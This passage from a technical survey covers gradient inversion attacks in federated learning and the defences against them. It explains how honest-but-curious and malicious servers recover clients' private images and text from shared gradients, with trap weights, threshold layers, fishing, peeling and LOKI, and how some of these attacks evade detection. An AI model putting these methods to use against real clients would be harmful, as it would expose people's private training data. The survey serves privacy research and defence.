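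DAGER's results depend more on the total number of tokens, T, than on the number of sentences. With GPT-2, it recovered 64 short CoLA sentences perfectly, but almost nothing from 64 film reviews. It also perfectly recovered a single court document cut to 512 tokens. Once T reaches d, the gradient can have full rank. Its span is then the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test. In that case, DAGER keeps only the d − 20 strongest directions, which lets it recover some of the text. This is why it still scored 30.3 on 128 CoLA sentences.

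For decoders, DAGER therefore stops recovering text fairly abruptly above a certain batch size, which is higher for larger models. Its test stops working when the span fills the space, whereas SPEAR gets steadily slower well before it runs out of information. Other parts of the gradient may still leak information. DAGER is also slow on large batches, taking about five hours for each batch of 128 film reviews on LLaMa-2.

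On BERT, DAGER recovered single sentences perfectly, but with batches of eight its score fell to 67.8 on CoLA and 37.1 on film reviews. BERT's embeddings had as many dimensions as GPT-2's, so the decline came from the number of combinations DAGER had to search.

In LoRA fine-tuning, DAGER can apply the same test to one of LoRA's small matrices, but T must then be less than that matrix's rank instead of d. Petrov and colleagues report a score of about 95 at a rank of 256. At a rank of 16, a single sentence of 16 tokens would already reach this limit.

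### Text that supplies its own labels

Petrov and colleagues mostly attacked models being trained to classify a sentence's sentiment. Each sentence there has one label, separate from its text, and DAGER recovers the sentence without knowing the label. Clients more often train a language model to predict the next token. The label at each position is then the next token in the text, so an attacker who recovers a sentence in the right order also has nearly all its labels, matched to the right inputs. Label counts alone would reveal how often each token occurs, but not the order. When GPT-2 was trained this way, DAGER again scored more than 99 with batches of 16 and 32. It missed the last token of each sentence, which serves as a label but never as an input.

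This overlap between text and labels can make tests of attacks misleading. Many gradient-matching attacks assume that the attacker knows the labels. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIGER* that in next-token training, this assumption would give the attacker the text itself. When they adapted LAMP to work without labels, it recovered nothing, even from a single sentence.

Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found another problem with earlier tests. Every implementation they examined calculated the client's gradient with the model in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout. Dropout randomly sets values inside the network to zero during training. With dropout on, LAMP's reconstructions were much worse, and Wang and Li concluded that such attacks pose little threat to language models in ordinary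 federated learning. They did not test DAGER, but dropout should also interfere with it if the model applies dropout to the embeddings, because the altered vectors would no longer match those in the vocabulary. Models without dropout would not have this protection.

Ordinary local training, however, did little to stop DAGER. With 16 film reviews and 40 local steps on GPT-2, DAGER still scored 95.4. The embeddings entering the first layer don't change when clients keep the embedding table fixed. Raising the learning rate fivefold changed the later layers more and lowered the score to 84.2.

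### Text attacks that tolerate noise

In the first layer, DAGER accepts a token only if its embedding lies within 0.00001 of the span, so a little noise moves the span and makes the real tokens fail. TIGER, the attack by Kalikman and colleagues, replaces this pass-or-fail test with a search. It adjusts a dummy embedding to bring the resulting vectors close to the spans in the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest token in the vocabulary. Errors in one layer can partly cancel those in another.

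The researchers tested a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with 16-token passages, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Batch size | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, σ = 10⁻⁵ | TIGER, σ = 10⁻⁴ | TIGER, σ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
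| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Without noise, the batch size made little difference. At σ = 10⁻⁴, increasing the batch from one passage to eight cut TIGER's score by more than two thirds. Combining noise with larger batches therefore protected the text much better than either did alone. The model's accuracy on a question-answering test barely changed until σ exceeded 10⁻², so clients could have added more noise than the table covers.

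DAGER scored zero at every noise level in this comparison, but that probably exaggerates its weakness. Kalikman and colleagues seem to have used the standard version, whereas Petrov and colleagues had adapted it to noise by averaging distances over several layers. The adapted version scored 74.0 on single film reviews at σ = 10⁻⁵ and 20.7 at 10⁻⁴. The two papers' results also differ at lower numerical precision. DAGER scored above 99 on 16-bit models in its original tests, but when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in a 16-bit format, it scored zero while TIGER still scored 94.5.

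For encoders, TIGER must adjust all the tokens together. Several dummy sentences can then converge to the same real one, so the attack penalizes dummy sentences that don't together cover the whole span. With 16 passages of 16 tokens, TIGER scored 60.3, compared with 23.3 for LAMP, but noise of 10⁻⁵ erased the difference. TIGER also assumes that the attacker knows the length of every passage, and, like DAGER, it loses its signal when T approaches d.

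Another successor, *SOMP* (2026), relies on attention layers dividing their work among parallel "heads". It scores each token against each head's part of the gradient, then combines the scores to choose candidate tokens. A later stage looks for a small set of candidate texts whose gradients combine to give the shared gradient.

### Guessing too large a batch

Images have no vocabulary to test, and many networks use activation functions that don't produce exact zeros. Bouros and Liavas therefore use the span of a layer's inputs to guide ordinary gradient matching, either as a strict limit on the search or as a looser penalty.

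Both versions need the batch size to decide how many dimensions the span has. Noise usually gives the gradient full rank, which hides the batch size, so Bouros and Liavas tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrongly. The table gives LPIPS scores (lower is better) for CIFAR-10 images on a fully connected ReLU network, with the guessed batch size in brackets:

| Real batch size | Attack | Guess too low | Correct | Guess too high |
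|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Looser version | 0.236 (12) | 0.161 | 0.034 (32) |
| 16 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.292 (12) | 0.206 | 0.155 (32) |
| 32 | Looser version | 0.221 (26) | 0.137 | 0.043 (64) |
| 32 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.374 (26) | 0.350 | 0.288 (64) |
| 64 | Looser version | 0.261 (56) | 0.206 | 0.200 (96) |
| 64 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.491 (56) | 0.482 | 0.452 (96) |
| 128 | Looser version | 0.452 (112) | 0.474 | 0.483 (160) |
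| 128 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.557 (112) | 0.565 | 0.555 (160) |

Guessing too high usually helped, as in the earlier example with 16 images, and never did much harm. Guessing too low leaves at least one image without a dummy of its own. A guess of 112 appears to do better only because the scoring counts 112 images instead of 128. When Bouros and Liavas compared the best 112 images from each attack, the low guess did worse. The scores for high guesses assume that the attacker can recognise and discard the bad reconstructions, which is usually easy with photographs.

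A client therefore gains little by hiding its batch size if the attacker can guess a reasonable upper limit. Even with a high guess, though, recovery is worse for larger batches. Bouros and Liavas measured the cosine similarity between recovered and real features on VGG-16, without giving the attacker the labels. Guessing 32 for a batch of 16 raised the strict version's similarity from 0.922 to 0.999, but guessing 300 for a batch of 256 raised it only from 0.614 to 0.631. Giving the attacker the labels helped far more, raising the similarity to 0.957 for a batch of 256. An attacker who can work out how many times each label occurs may therefore recover the inputs much better.

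Bouros and Liavas clipped the gradient of each example to a length of at most 1 and added Gaussian noise, using batches of 32. They could still recognise some images from the fully connected network when the noise had as much energy as the gradient, and some from VGG-16 when it had about 32 times as much. A likely reason is that the noise spreads over millions of entries, while the useful part of each fully connected layer's gradient lies in at most 32 directions. Keeping only the strongest directions therefore removes much of the noise. The looser version of the attack generally did better than the older methods at these noise levels, although all the attacks did poorly on the fully connected network once the noise had three times the gradient's energy. Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that the noise they added may give only weak formal privacy guarantees, and they did not measure how much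 it would reduce a trained model's accuracy.

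## Isolating single examples: passive and malicious servers

SPEAR and its successors separate a batch by analysing a whole layer's gradient, but a simpler attack needs only one neuron. If a ReLU neuron in a fully connected layer outputs more than zero for just one example in the batch, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that example exactly, as with a batch of one.

### Why larger batches leave fewer such neurons

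Suppose a neuron fires for a share q of all examples. If the examples are independent, the chance that it fires for exactly one example in a batch of B is

$$Bq(1-q)^{B-1}$$

| Share of examples that make the neuron fire | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | almost never | almost never |
| 10% | 39% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 37% |

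The neurons most useful for isolating an example fire for about one example per batch on average, but in large batches even these fire for exactly one example only 37% of the time. As the batch grows, a useful neuron has to fire for a smaller share of examples, and an untrained network has few neurons that selective.

It does have some. If every neuron fired for a random half of the images, a thousand neurons would practically never isolate an image in a batch of 100. Yet when Boenisch and colleagues used 1,000 neurons with random weights, an honest-but-curious server recovered 20 to 26% of the images in batches of 100 from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi explain why by splitting a neuron's weighted sum into two parts, where x̄ is the average image:

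$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\bar x + w\cdot(x-\bar x)$$

The first part is the same for every image. If it is large and positive, the neuron fires for almost all of them. If it is strongly negative, the neuron fires only for images that differ greatly from the average.

Boenisch and colleagues also tested film reviews. The server recovered 90% of the reviews in batches of 20, 55% in batches of 50, 25% in batches of 100 and 13% in batches of 200. That is 18 reviews per batch at the smallest size and 25 to 28 per batch at the larger sizes. Larger batches therefore made each review less likely to be recovered but did not reduce the number recovered per batch.

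Gradient matching works less well as the model trains, but this attack worked slightly better. Over 30 passes through the data, the share of images recovered from batches of 100 rose from 5% to 17% on handwritten digits and from 23% to 27% on CIFAR-10.

### The convex-hull limit

A neuron fires when w · x + b is positive, so its boundary is a flat surface in the space of inputs. The neuron can isolate an example only if this surface separates it from the rest of the batch. This is possible only for examples at the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every example. For instance, if each example is a single number, a neuron can isolate only the smallest or the largest, even in a batch of thousands.

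Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, used this to limit how many examples such an attack can recover. For random examples with d values each, the expected number of corners grows no faster than

- $B^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ if the examples are spread evenly through a ball,
- $(\log B)^{d-1}$ if they are spread evenly through a cube, or
- $(\log B)^{(d-1)/2}$ if they follow a normal distribution.

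With two values per record, the first rate is the cube root of B, so a batch 1,000 times larger has only about ten times as many corners. The share an attacker can recover falls towards zero as the batch grows.

The limit is much looser for images. The first exponent is 0.999 for CIFAR images, so the number of corners can grow almost in proportion to batch size. The attacker's main difficulty is then finding neurons whose boundaries cut off those corners. Diana and colleagues point out that real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, which could tighten the limit.

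### Making neurons fire rarely

A malicious server can choose weights that isolate more examples. Boenisch and colleagues call theirs trap weights. For each neuron, the server draws random negative weights for half of the input values. It gives the other half the same weights with the sign reversed, multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the negative half usually outweighs the positive half, and the neuron does not activate for most examples.

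The factor has to suit the data. With 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 ImageNet photographs, they found:

| Factor s | Neurons that fired for at least one image | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 46% |
| 0.995 | almost all | 6% |

At a factor of 0.98, most neurons never fire, and at 0.995, most fire for several images. The best factor was 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for handwritten digits. A server can find the best factor using public images of the same size, or images that leak during an earlier, honest round.

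At the best factor, trap weights raised the share of ImageNet photographs recovered in batches of 100 from 22% to 46%. For batches of 200, recovery fell to 29%, or to 40% with 3,000 neurons. Averaging the gradients of 20 batches of 100 digits reduced recovery from 54% to 2%.

A server can still recover individual examples when clients take several local training steps before sharing an update. If only one example activates a neuron during those steps, the neuron's total weight change is still a multiple of that example. In a test with a fully connected network and clients that each held five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, the server recovered 58% of the images after one local pass over the data and 62% after five.

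In a convolutional network, the server must also set the early filters to pass the image through unchanged. Local training alters these filters, so recovery quickly gets worse. On ImageNet, the distance between recovered and original images rose from 0.001 after one local pass to 139 after two.

### Adding a layer of thresholds

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put an extra fully connected layer in front of the network. The neurons in this layer all have the same weights, which measure something simple such as an image's average brightness. Their biases differ, so each neuron activates above a different brightness.

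Suppose one neuron fires when an image's brightness is above 0.4 and the next fires when it is above 0.5. An image with a brightness of 0.45 makes only the first fire, while images brighter than 0.5 make both fire. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's cancels the brighter images, and the ratio of what remains gives the 0.45 image. The server can therefore isolate an image from the middle of the batch, which it could not do with a single neuron, so the convex-hull limit does not apply. The brighter images cancel only if each has the same sensitivity at both neurons. Gong and colleagues explain that the server can ensure this by giving the neurons identical outgoing weights.

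The server uses a small public sample to estimate how brightness varies across images, then places the thresholds so that an image is equally likely to fall into any of k bins. An image has a bin to itself with probability $(1-1/k)^{B-1}$, which is 67% for 64 images and 156 bins. Fowl and colleagues give a lower estimate of just over 50% because they assume every pattern of full and empty bins is equally likely. In their test with 64 ImageNet photographs and 128 bins, they recovered most of the images almost perfectly, with an average PSNR of 75.75 decibels.

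The server needs proportionally more bins to recover the same share of a larger batch. Each bin adds 150,528 weights for ImageNet photographs, so 128 bins add more than 19 million.

To recover just one image, the server needs only two neurons, with a narrow bin between them sized to contain one image on average. The bin then contains exactly one about 37% of the time, whatever the batch size. Fowl and colleagues again give a more cautious figure of one batch in four. They recovered a photograph of a minibus from the average gradient of 16,384 images, and it was so sharp that they blanked out the licence plate before publishing it.

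### Magnifying one example's gradient

A server can also leave the architecture alone and change only the last layer, as Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, did. During backpropagation, each example sends the following signal from the last layer to the layers before it, where $w_i$ is the list of weights for class i:

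$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-y_i)\,w_i$$

The server picks a target class c, sets every other class's weights to zero and gives those classes large biases. The gradient passed back to the earlier layers is then $(p_c-y_c)\,w_c$. The large biases push $p_c$ close to zero, so this gradient is about $-w_c$ for an example from the target class and almost zero for any other example. Nearly all of the gradient in the earlier layers therefore comes from the target class.

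If the batch has several examples of that class, the server makes the class's score depend on a single feature. Examples above a threshold get a probability near 1 and contribute almost nothing to the gradient, which leaves only those below it. The gradient also reveals the average value of that feature. The server uses this average as the next threshold, removing roughly half of the remaining examples each round. In batches of 256 images from one class, isolating an image took about eight rounds on average.

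When a client takes part only once, the server has to guess a good threshold from other clients' updates. In batches of ten images from the target class, the guessed threshold isolated exactly one image 39% of the time, caught none 35% of the time, and caught two or more the rest of the time.

Fishing isolates one example's gradient, but the server still has to reconstruct the image from it. With Geiping and colleagues' attack, the best reconstruction from a batch of 32 ImageNet photographs averaged 17.4 decibels, compared with 14.0 without fishing. The server also learns the recovered image's label, because it chose the target class.

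### Moving the thresholds over several rounds

Diana and colleagues use thresholds like those of Fowl and colleagues, but assume nothing about how the data vary. Their server requests gradients from the same client over several rounds and moves the thresholds each time. If two neighbouring neurons give the same ratio, no example lies between their thresholds. If the ratios differ, the server divides the gap further until it has isolated each example.

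The server also sets the output biases to 10²⁵, so the inputs hardly affect the model's predictions and each example's sensitivity stays the same from round to round. The attack relies on the client using exactly the same examples in every round.

The researchers tested it on HARUS, a table of smartphone motion recordings with 561 values per record. With 1,000 neurons and a batch of 4,096 records, the server recovered 0.15% after one round, 71% after ten and 99.98% after 50. Trap weights recovered 2.2% after 50 rounds. A larger batch requires more rounds, but if the layer has at least as many neurons as the batch has examples, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the batch size.

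### ARES: using the layers already in the network

Copying an image through a network's convolutional layers works only if the pixel values are not negative, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Clients often rescale images so that about half the values are negative. Gong and colleagues designed ARES to avoid this problem without adding a layer:

1. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights, sets the later ones to pass their input through, and turns the biases of an existing fully connected layer into thresholds.
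2. It uses the returned gradient to isolate each example's features h, the values entering that layer.
3. It looks for the simplest image that would produce those features.

The third step treats the features as incomplete measurements of the image. Most photographs need only a few large coefficients when we describe them as a sum of wave patterns, as the JPEG format does. ARES looks for a list of coefficients α that is mostly zeros and fits the features:

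$$\min_{\alpha}\ \lVert\alpha\rVert_1 + \lVert h-\mu A\alpha-\mu b\rVert_2$$

A converts the coefficients into the first layer's weighted sums, b is that layer's bias, and μ is a scale factor that roughly accounts for ReLU. The first term favours coefficients of zero, and the second penalises a poor match with the features. The same approach works for audio and for text embeddings, which also have compact descriptions.

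In a network with several fully connected layers, ARES uses the second layer to separate examples that are still mixed in the first. The first layer therefore doesn't need more neurons than the batch has examples. Gong and colleagues report PSNRs up to seven times those of earlier attacks, but this ratio is hard to interpret because PSNR is logarithmic.

### Whether clients would notice

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that a malicious server can't recover data effectively without leaving signs a client could detect. An added layer is the easiest to catch. If clients have their own copy of the architecture and receive parameters for an unknown layer, standard software either reports an error or ignores them. Filters that copy the image are also easy to find, because one weight in each is far larger than the rest.

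Clients can also check the gradients. One test divides the length of the largest single-example gradient in a layer by the combined length of all the others, and flags a ratio above 1. It works well against fishing, which makes one example dominate. But when Wang and Li tried it on Fowl and colleagues' attack, the ratio stayed close to 0, because many examples contribute to the threshold layer's gradient. That layer's weights were conspicuous, though, with the same values repeated for every neuron. Wen and colleagues warn that a client who rejects dominant gradients would also reject some honest models, because such gradients also occur naturally.

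Trap weights are harder to spot because, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their overall distribution is almost the same as that of ordinary random weights. But each positive weight is exactly s times the size of one of the same neuron's negative weights, so a client who knew the method could look for matching pairs. Anyone who checks can also see the pass-through filters and identical rows of weights in ARES.

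Wang and Li consider an attack called SEER the hardest to detect. The server trains the malicious weights instead of setting them by a rule, so they have no obvious pattern. SEER can extract an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li found that the attack depends on batch normalisation and on clients taking a single local step, and that it is much less effective with other kinds of normalisation or several local steps.

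They conclude that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems that use detection. This is reasonable where hospitals or banks run their own software and can inspect each model. It is less reassuring for phone users, because the company that runs the server often also writes the client software. Fowl and colleagues add that a threshold layer could train normally for many rounds before the server activated it, so a single initial inspection would not be enough.

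### Peeling a batch of three

Inspecting the model can't reveal a passive server, because the server changes nothing. In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi showed that such a server can recover far more than the examples that neurons happen to isolate. Once it has recovered an example, it can calculate that example's gradient and subtract it from the total. If a neuron fired for that example and one other, only the other's contribution remains, and the server can recover that example too. Decoders for Luby transform codes, which protect messages against lost data, use the same process, called peeling.

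An example batch has three records, each a single number: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first two belong to class 1 and the third to class 2. The network has three ReLU neurons, whose outputs $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the amounts by which the record exceeds 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The logit for class 1 is $3a_1+a_2+a_3-0.5$, and the logit for class 2 is always 0. This gives the three records class 1 probabilities of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

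The server sees only the averaged gradients, which it multiplies by three to get totals:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.5 | all three |
| Total bias gradient | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Total weight gradient | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| **Ratio** | 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| **Ratio after subtracting 0.9** | – | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| **Ratio after also subtracting 0.5** | – | – | 0.2 |

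If the records must lie between 0 and 1, the server can discard 1.17, but both 0.9 and 0.61 look plausible. The server tests each number by running it through its own copy of the model and computing the bias gradient each label would give. For 0.9 at neuron 1, class 1 would give 3 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.6 and class 2 would give 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The observed value is −0.6, so the record is real and belongs to class 1. For 0.61 at neuron 2, the two labels would give −0.44 and 0.56. Neither matches the observed −0.7, so the server rejects 0.61 as a blend.

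The server then subtracts the gradient of the record 0.9 and its label from the gradients of all three neurons. Neuron 2 now returns 0.5, and its bias gradient of −0.5 matches class 1. After the server subtracts this record's gradient too, neuron 3 returns 0.2, and its bias gradient of 0.4 matches class 2.

No neuron could have isolated 0.5 in the original batch, because 0.5 lies between the other two numbers. Removing 0.9 made 0.5 the largest number left. Peeling gets past the convex-hull limit because each subtraction can turn an interior example into a corner.

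### How each input gets its own label

In a network with more layers, the server uses backpropagation for the same test. Let $J_{kj}$ be the amount by which the logit of class k changes when neuron j's weighted sum increases slightly. An input with predicted probabilities p and label c has this sensitivity at neuron j:

$$s_j(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k J_{kj}-J_{cj}$$

Once the server has a candidate input, it can evaluate this formula for each possible label. It compares $s_j(c)/B$ with what remains of the bias gradient, using only the neurons that returned the candidate. If one of the K labels fits, the server accepts both the input and that label.

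The peeling attack tests each label on neurons where only one example remains, rather than counting labels from the last layer's totals, so other examples with the same label can't interfere. It could confuse two labels only if they had equal values of J at all of those neurons, which has zero probability when the weights are random and continuous. Across eight datasets, every label the attack recovered was correct.

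Checking each candidate also prevents errors from spreading. If the server subtracted a blend by mistake, it would corrupt every later step.

### What a passive server recovered

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, random weights and a single round of FedSGD. The table gives the average share of examples recovered when the server only observed:

| Dataset | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 | B = 1,024 |
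|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% | 4.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| HARUS (motion recordings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

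Recovery was nearly complete for batches of up to 128 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not on the other image datasets, although their summary describes it that way for image datasets in general. On layers of the same width, SPEAR++ recovered fewer than half of CIFAR-10 batches of 100, but the comparison is rough because its tests counted whole batches and used a deeper network.

When the batch grew from 128 to 256 ImageNet photographs, the absolute number recovered fell from about 121 to 45, and at 1,024 it was about seven. Each recovered example makes the next ones easier to isolate, so peeling tends to either continue through most of the batch or stop early. In one batch of 256, the server recovered 17 examples in the first pass, then 18, 13, 10 and 3, for a total of 61, or 24% of the batch. After that, every neuron that still had a gradient was responding to at least two unknown examples.

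The results on handwritten digits and letters are probably poor because the images differ so much. Photographs are fairly bright on average, so many neurons tend strongly to fire for nearly all of them or hardly any. Digits are mostly black, with strokes in different places, so their average is faint compared with the differences between them. As a result, fewer neurons are selective enough to start the peeling.

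The server recovers atypical examples first because they activate neurons that rarely fire. In the ImageNet batches, these examples were visibly darker than the rest. Fishing has the same bias. Wen and colleagues found that the number of rounds needed to isolate an outlier grows with log B, while reaching the middle example takes about B log B rounds. They warn that the outliers may belong to under-represented groups. A client's most unusual records may therefore be much less protected than the average recovery rate suggests.

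### Peeling with altered biases

A malicious server can keep the peeling going longer by controlling how many examples make each neuron fire. Luby's codes work best when a few combinations contain one piece of the message, about half contain two, a sixth contain three, and a small number contain many. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the neurons' biases to imitate this pattern.

Their stronger version chooses the biases using one batch of public data similar to the clients'. It recovered 99% of the images in batches of 350 CIFAR-10 images and 400 clothing images, and every record in batches of 512 motion recordings. In batches of 1,024, it recovered 47% of CIFAR-10 images. A version without public data recovered 98% of 300 ImageNet photographs but only 11% of 300 motion recordings. It assumes that input values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are nearly independent, which fits some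 datasets much better than others.

They also combined peeling with trap weights, which recovered none of the CIFAR-10 images. However, they set the factor s to 0.99 for every dataset. Boenisch and colleagues had recovered nothing from CIFAR-10 at that value but 54% of batches of 100 at 0.95, so the comparison understates what trap weights can do.

All these peeling results come from networks that begin with a fully connected layer. In a convolutional first layer, each filter's gradient sums contributions from every position in the image, so a single division can't recover the whole image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave such networks to future work, along with FedAvg. FedAvg's multiple local steps would make the subtraction harder, because the server would have to calculate a recovered example's gradients at intermediate models it doesn't receive. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic.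 Clients usually train at lower precision, so each subtraction would carry a larger rounding error into the next.

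## Defences combined with large batches, and where they fail

Averaging adds no randomness, so it hides an example only from an attacker who doesn't know the rest of the batch. An attacker who knows the other B − 1 examples can calculate their gradients and subtract them from the total:

$$g_t = B\,g-\sum_{k\neq t} g_k$$

In the first section's table, neuron 1 had an average weight gradient of (0.17, 0.21, 0.25) and an average bias gradient of 0.4. An attacker who knows the second image and its label doubles these averages and subtracts that image's gradients, (0.24, 0.12, 0.00) and 0.3. Dividing the remaining weight gradient, (0.10, 0.30, 0.50), by the remaining bias gradient, 0.5, gives the first image, (0.2, 0.6, 1.0).

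Apart from rounding errors, the subtraction works just as well with a batch of a million. Few attackers know all the other examples, but a server could come close by filling a training round with fake clients and including only one real one. The attacker needs to know even less when the target example is unusual. Unusual examples were the first to leak in the peeling and fishing attacks, and an example with a large gradient makes up a large part of the average. A reliable defence has to hide each example even from someone who knows all the others, or keep the attacker from seeing the gradient.

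### Noise

Suppose a client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the averaged gradient. To check whether a particular photograph is in the batch, an attacker who has subtracted the other examples can measure what remains along the direction of that photograph's gradient. The photograph contributes $\lVert g_t\rVert/B$ in that direction and the noise typically contributes σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

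$$\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert}{B\sigma}$$

For a gradient of length 1 and σ = 0.01, the ratio is 100 for a single example, 1 in a batch of 100 and 0.1 in a batch of 1,000. The same noise therefore hides each example better in a larger batch.

Noise in the bias gradient makes exact label counts harder to recover as the batch grows, but the attacker still learns the approximate mix of labels. In a batch of B examples, one more example of a class changes the averaged logit gradient by 1/B, so noise of size σ causes an error of about Bσ in the count. With σ = 0.01, the count is off by about one in a batch of 100 and by about ten in a batch of 1,000, which is about 1% of the batch in both cases.

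Wainakh and colleagues found that noise hindered their label-counting attack, LLG, less with larger batches. They explained that most classes are absent from a small batch and have gradients close to zero, so a little noise can flip their signs and make them look present. Larger batches contain more of the classes, which leaves fewer signs to flip. The version of LLG with auxiliary data beat random guessing at every noise level they tried, even at σ = 1, where the model itself failed to learn.

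Noise strong enough to stop an attack can also ruin the model. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects for DLG in 2019, using CIFAR-100 for the accuracy figures:

| Change to the gradient | Model accuracy | Stopped DLG? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
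| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 1% or less | Yes |
| Rounding to 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | No |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Laplacian noise, which produces more extreme values, gave almost the same results. None of these settings both stopped the attack and kept the accuracy.

### Pruning

Pruning looked like a better compromise. The client sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero and sends only the rest. Zhu and colleagues found that removing up to 10% of the entries had almost no effect on DLG, but removing more than about 20% made the recovered images unrecognisable. Developers already pruned over 99% of gradient entries to save bandwidth, and earlier work had shown that pruning this heavily need not reduce accuracy if clients compensate for the missing entries.

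Pruning also worked against label counting. When Wainakh and colleagues removed 80% of the gradient entries, LLG did worse than random guessing on batches of four or more, while the model's accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 93.3% to 91.9%. When clients took ten local steps, removing 40% was enough to bring LLG below random guessing on batches of eight or more.

In the scheme they used, clients hold back small gradient entries, add them up over several rounds, and send them once they are large enough. An entry that arrives late therefore combines gradients from several batches. This has an effect similar to that of a larger batch, which may explain part of the protection.

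But a pruned gradient can still contain plenty of information. By the earlier count of equations and unknowns, removing 90% of the entries lowers ResNet-56's limit from about 276 CIFAR-10 images to about 27, which is still far more than a single image. FedLeak even improved its search by ignoring half of the gradient.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested 90% pruning against five attacks on CIFAR-10. They scored the reconstructions with SSIM, where 1 means identical to the original. Pruning lowered the score of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 0.470 to 0.037, but that of CI-Net, a generator attack, only from 0.987 to 0.851. The test used a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which suits CI-Net especially well, but it still shows that a defence can defeat the early attacks and fail against a later one.

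### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates behind random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose two clients have gradient entries of 4 and 7 and share the secret number 20. The first adds it and sends 24, the second subtracts it and sends −13, and the server can recover only the sum, 11. Real protocols use integers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, so each masked value looks completely random. Clients can scale and round their gradients to integers first, although Zhu and colleagues thought the need for integers made the method incompatible with most convolutional networks.

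If 100 clients each compute one gradient on 64 images and the server sees only the sum, the result is equivalent to a gradient from a single batch of 6,400 images, which is far too large for gradient matching to work. The sum still reveals roughly how many examples of each class the clients have between them, but not which client has them.

The protocol protects the updates that clients send, but not the models they receive. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack in which the server sends all clients but one a model whose ReLU neurons never fire. Those clients return gradients of zero, so the sum is the remaining client's gradient. Other attacks compare sums from many rounds in which different clients took part.

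LOKI itself attacks all the clients at once. The server adds a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer to the model, and gives each client different filters:

1. Client 1's filters copy its images into the first group of channels and output zeros in all the other groups. Client 2's filters do the same with the second group, and so on.
2. In the fully connected layer, weights that receive zeros have gradients of zero.
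3. When the protocol adds up the updates, the weights connected to the first group contain only client 1's gradient, and those connected to the second group only client 2's.
4. The server separates the images within each group using thresholds like those of Fowl and colleagues.

With 100 clients holding 64 CIFAR-100 images each, LOKI recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images, or 83%, from one round of FedAvg and identified which client held each one. Across three datasets it recovered 76 to 86% of images, while earlier attacks recovered less than 1%. Adding clients doesn't stop the attack, because the server can add filters to handle them. The server can also handle larger local datasets by widening the fully connected layer.

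Clients could detect both LOKI and the attack with inactive neurons by checking whether they all received the same parameters. That check wouldn't detect Fowl and colleagues' original threshold layer, because every client receives the same one. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues note that this older attack also works on securely aggregated gradients if each client takes a single step and the layer is large enough.

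### Withholding the last layer

Label attacks usually rely on the last layer's gradient, so some systems encrypt only that layer. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add gradients without decrypting them, but it is too slow for many developers to apply to a whole model.

In their GDBR attack, Zhang and Chow calculate the missing logit gradient from an earlier layer. Take a ReLU neuron without a bias, with weights w, input x and sensitivity s. Its weight gradient is sx. Multiplying each entry by the matching weight and adding up the products gives

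$$w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=s\,(w\cdot x)=s\,a$$

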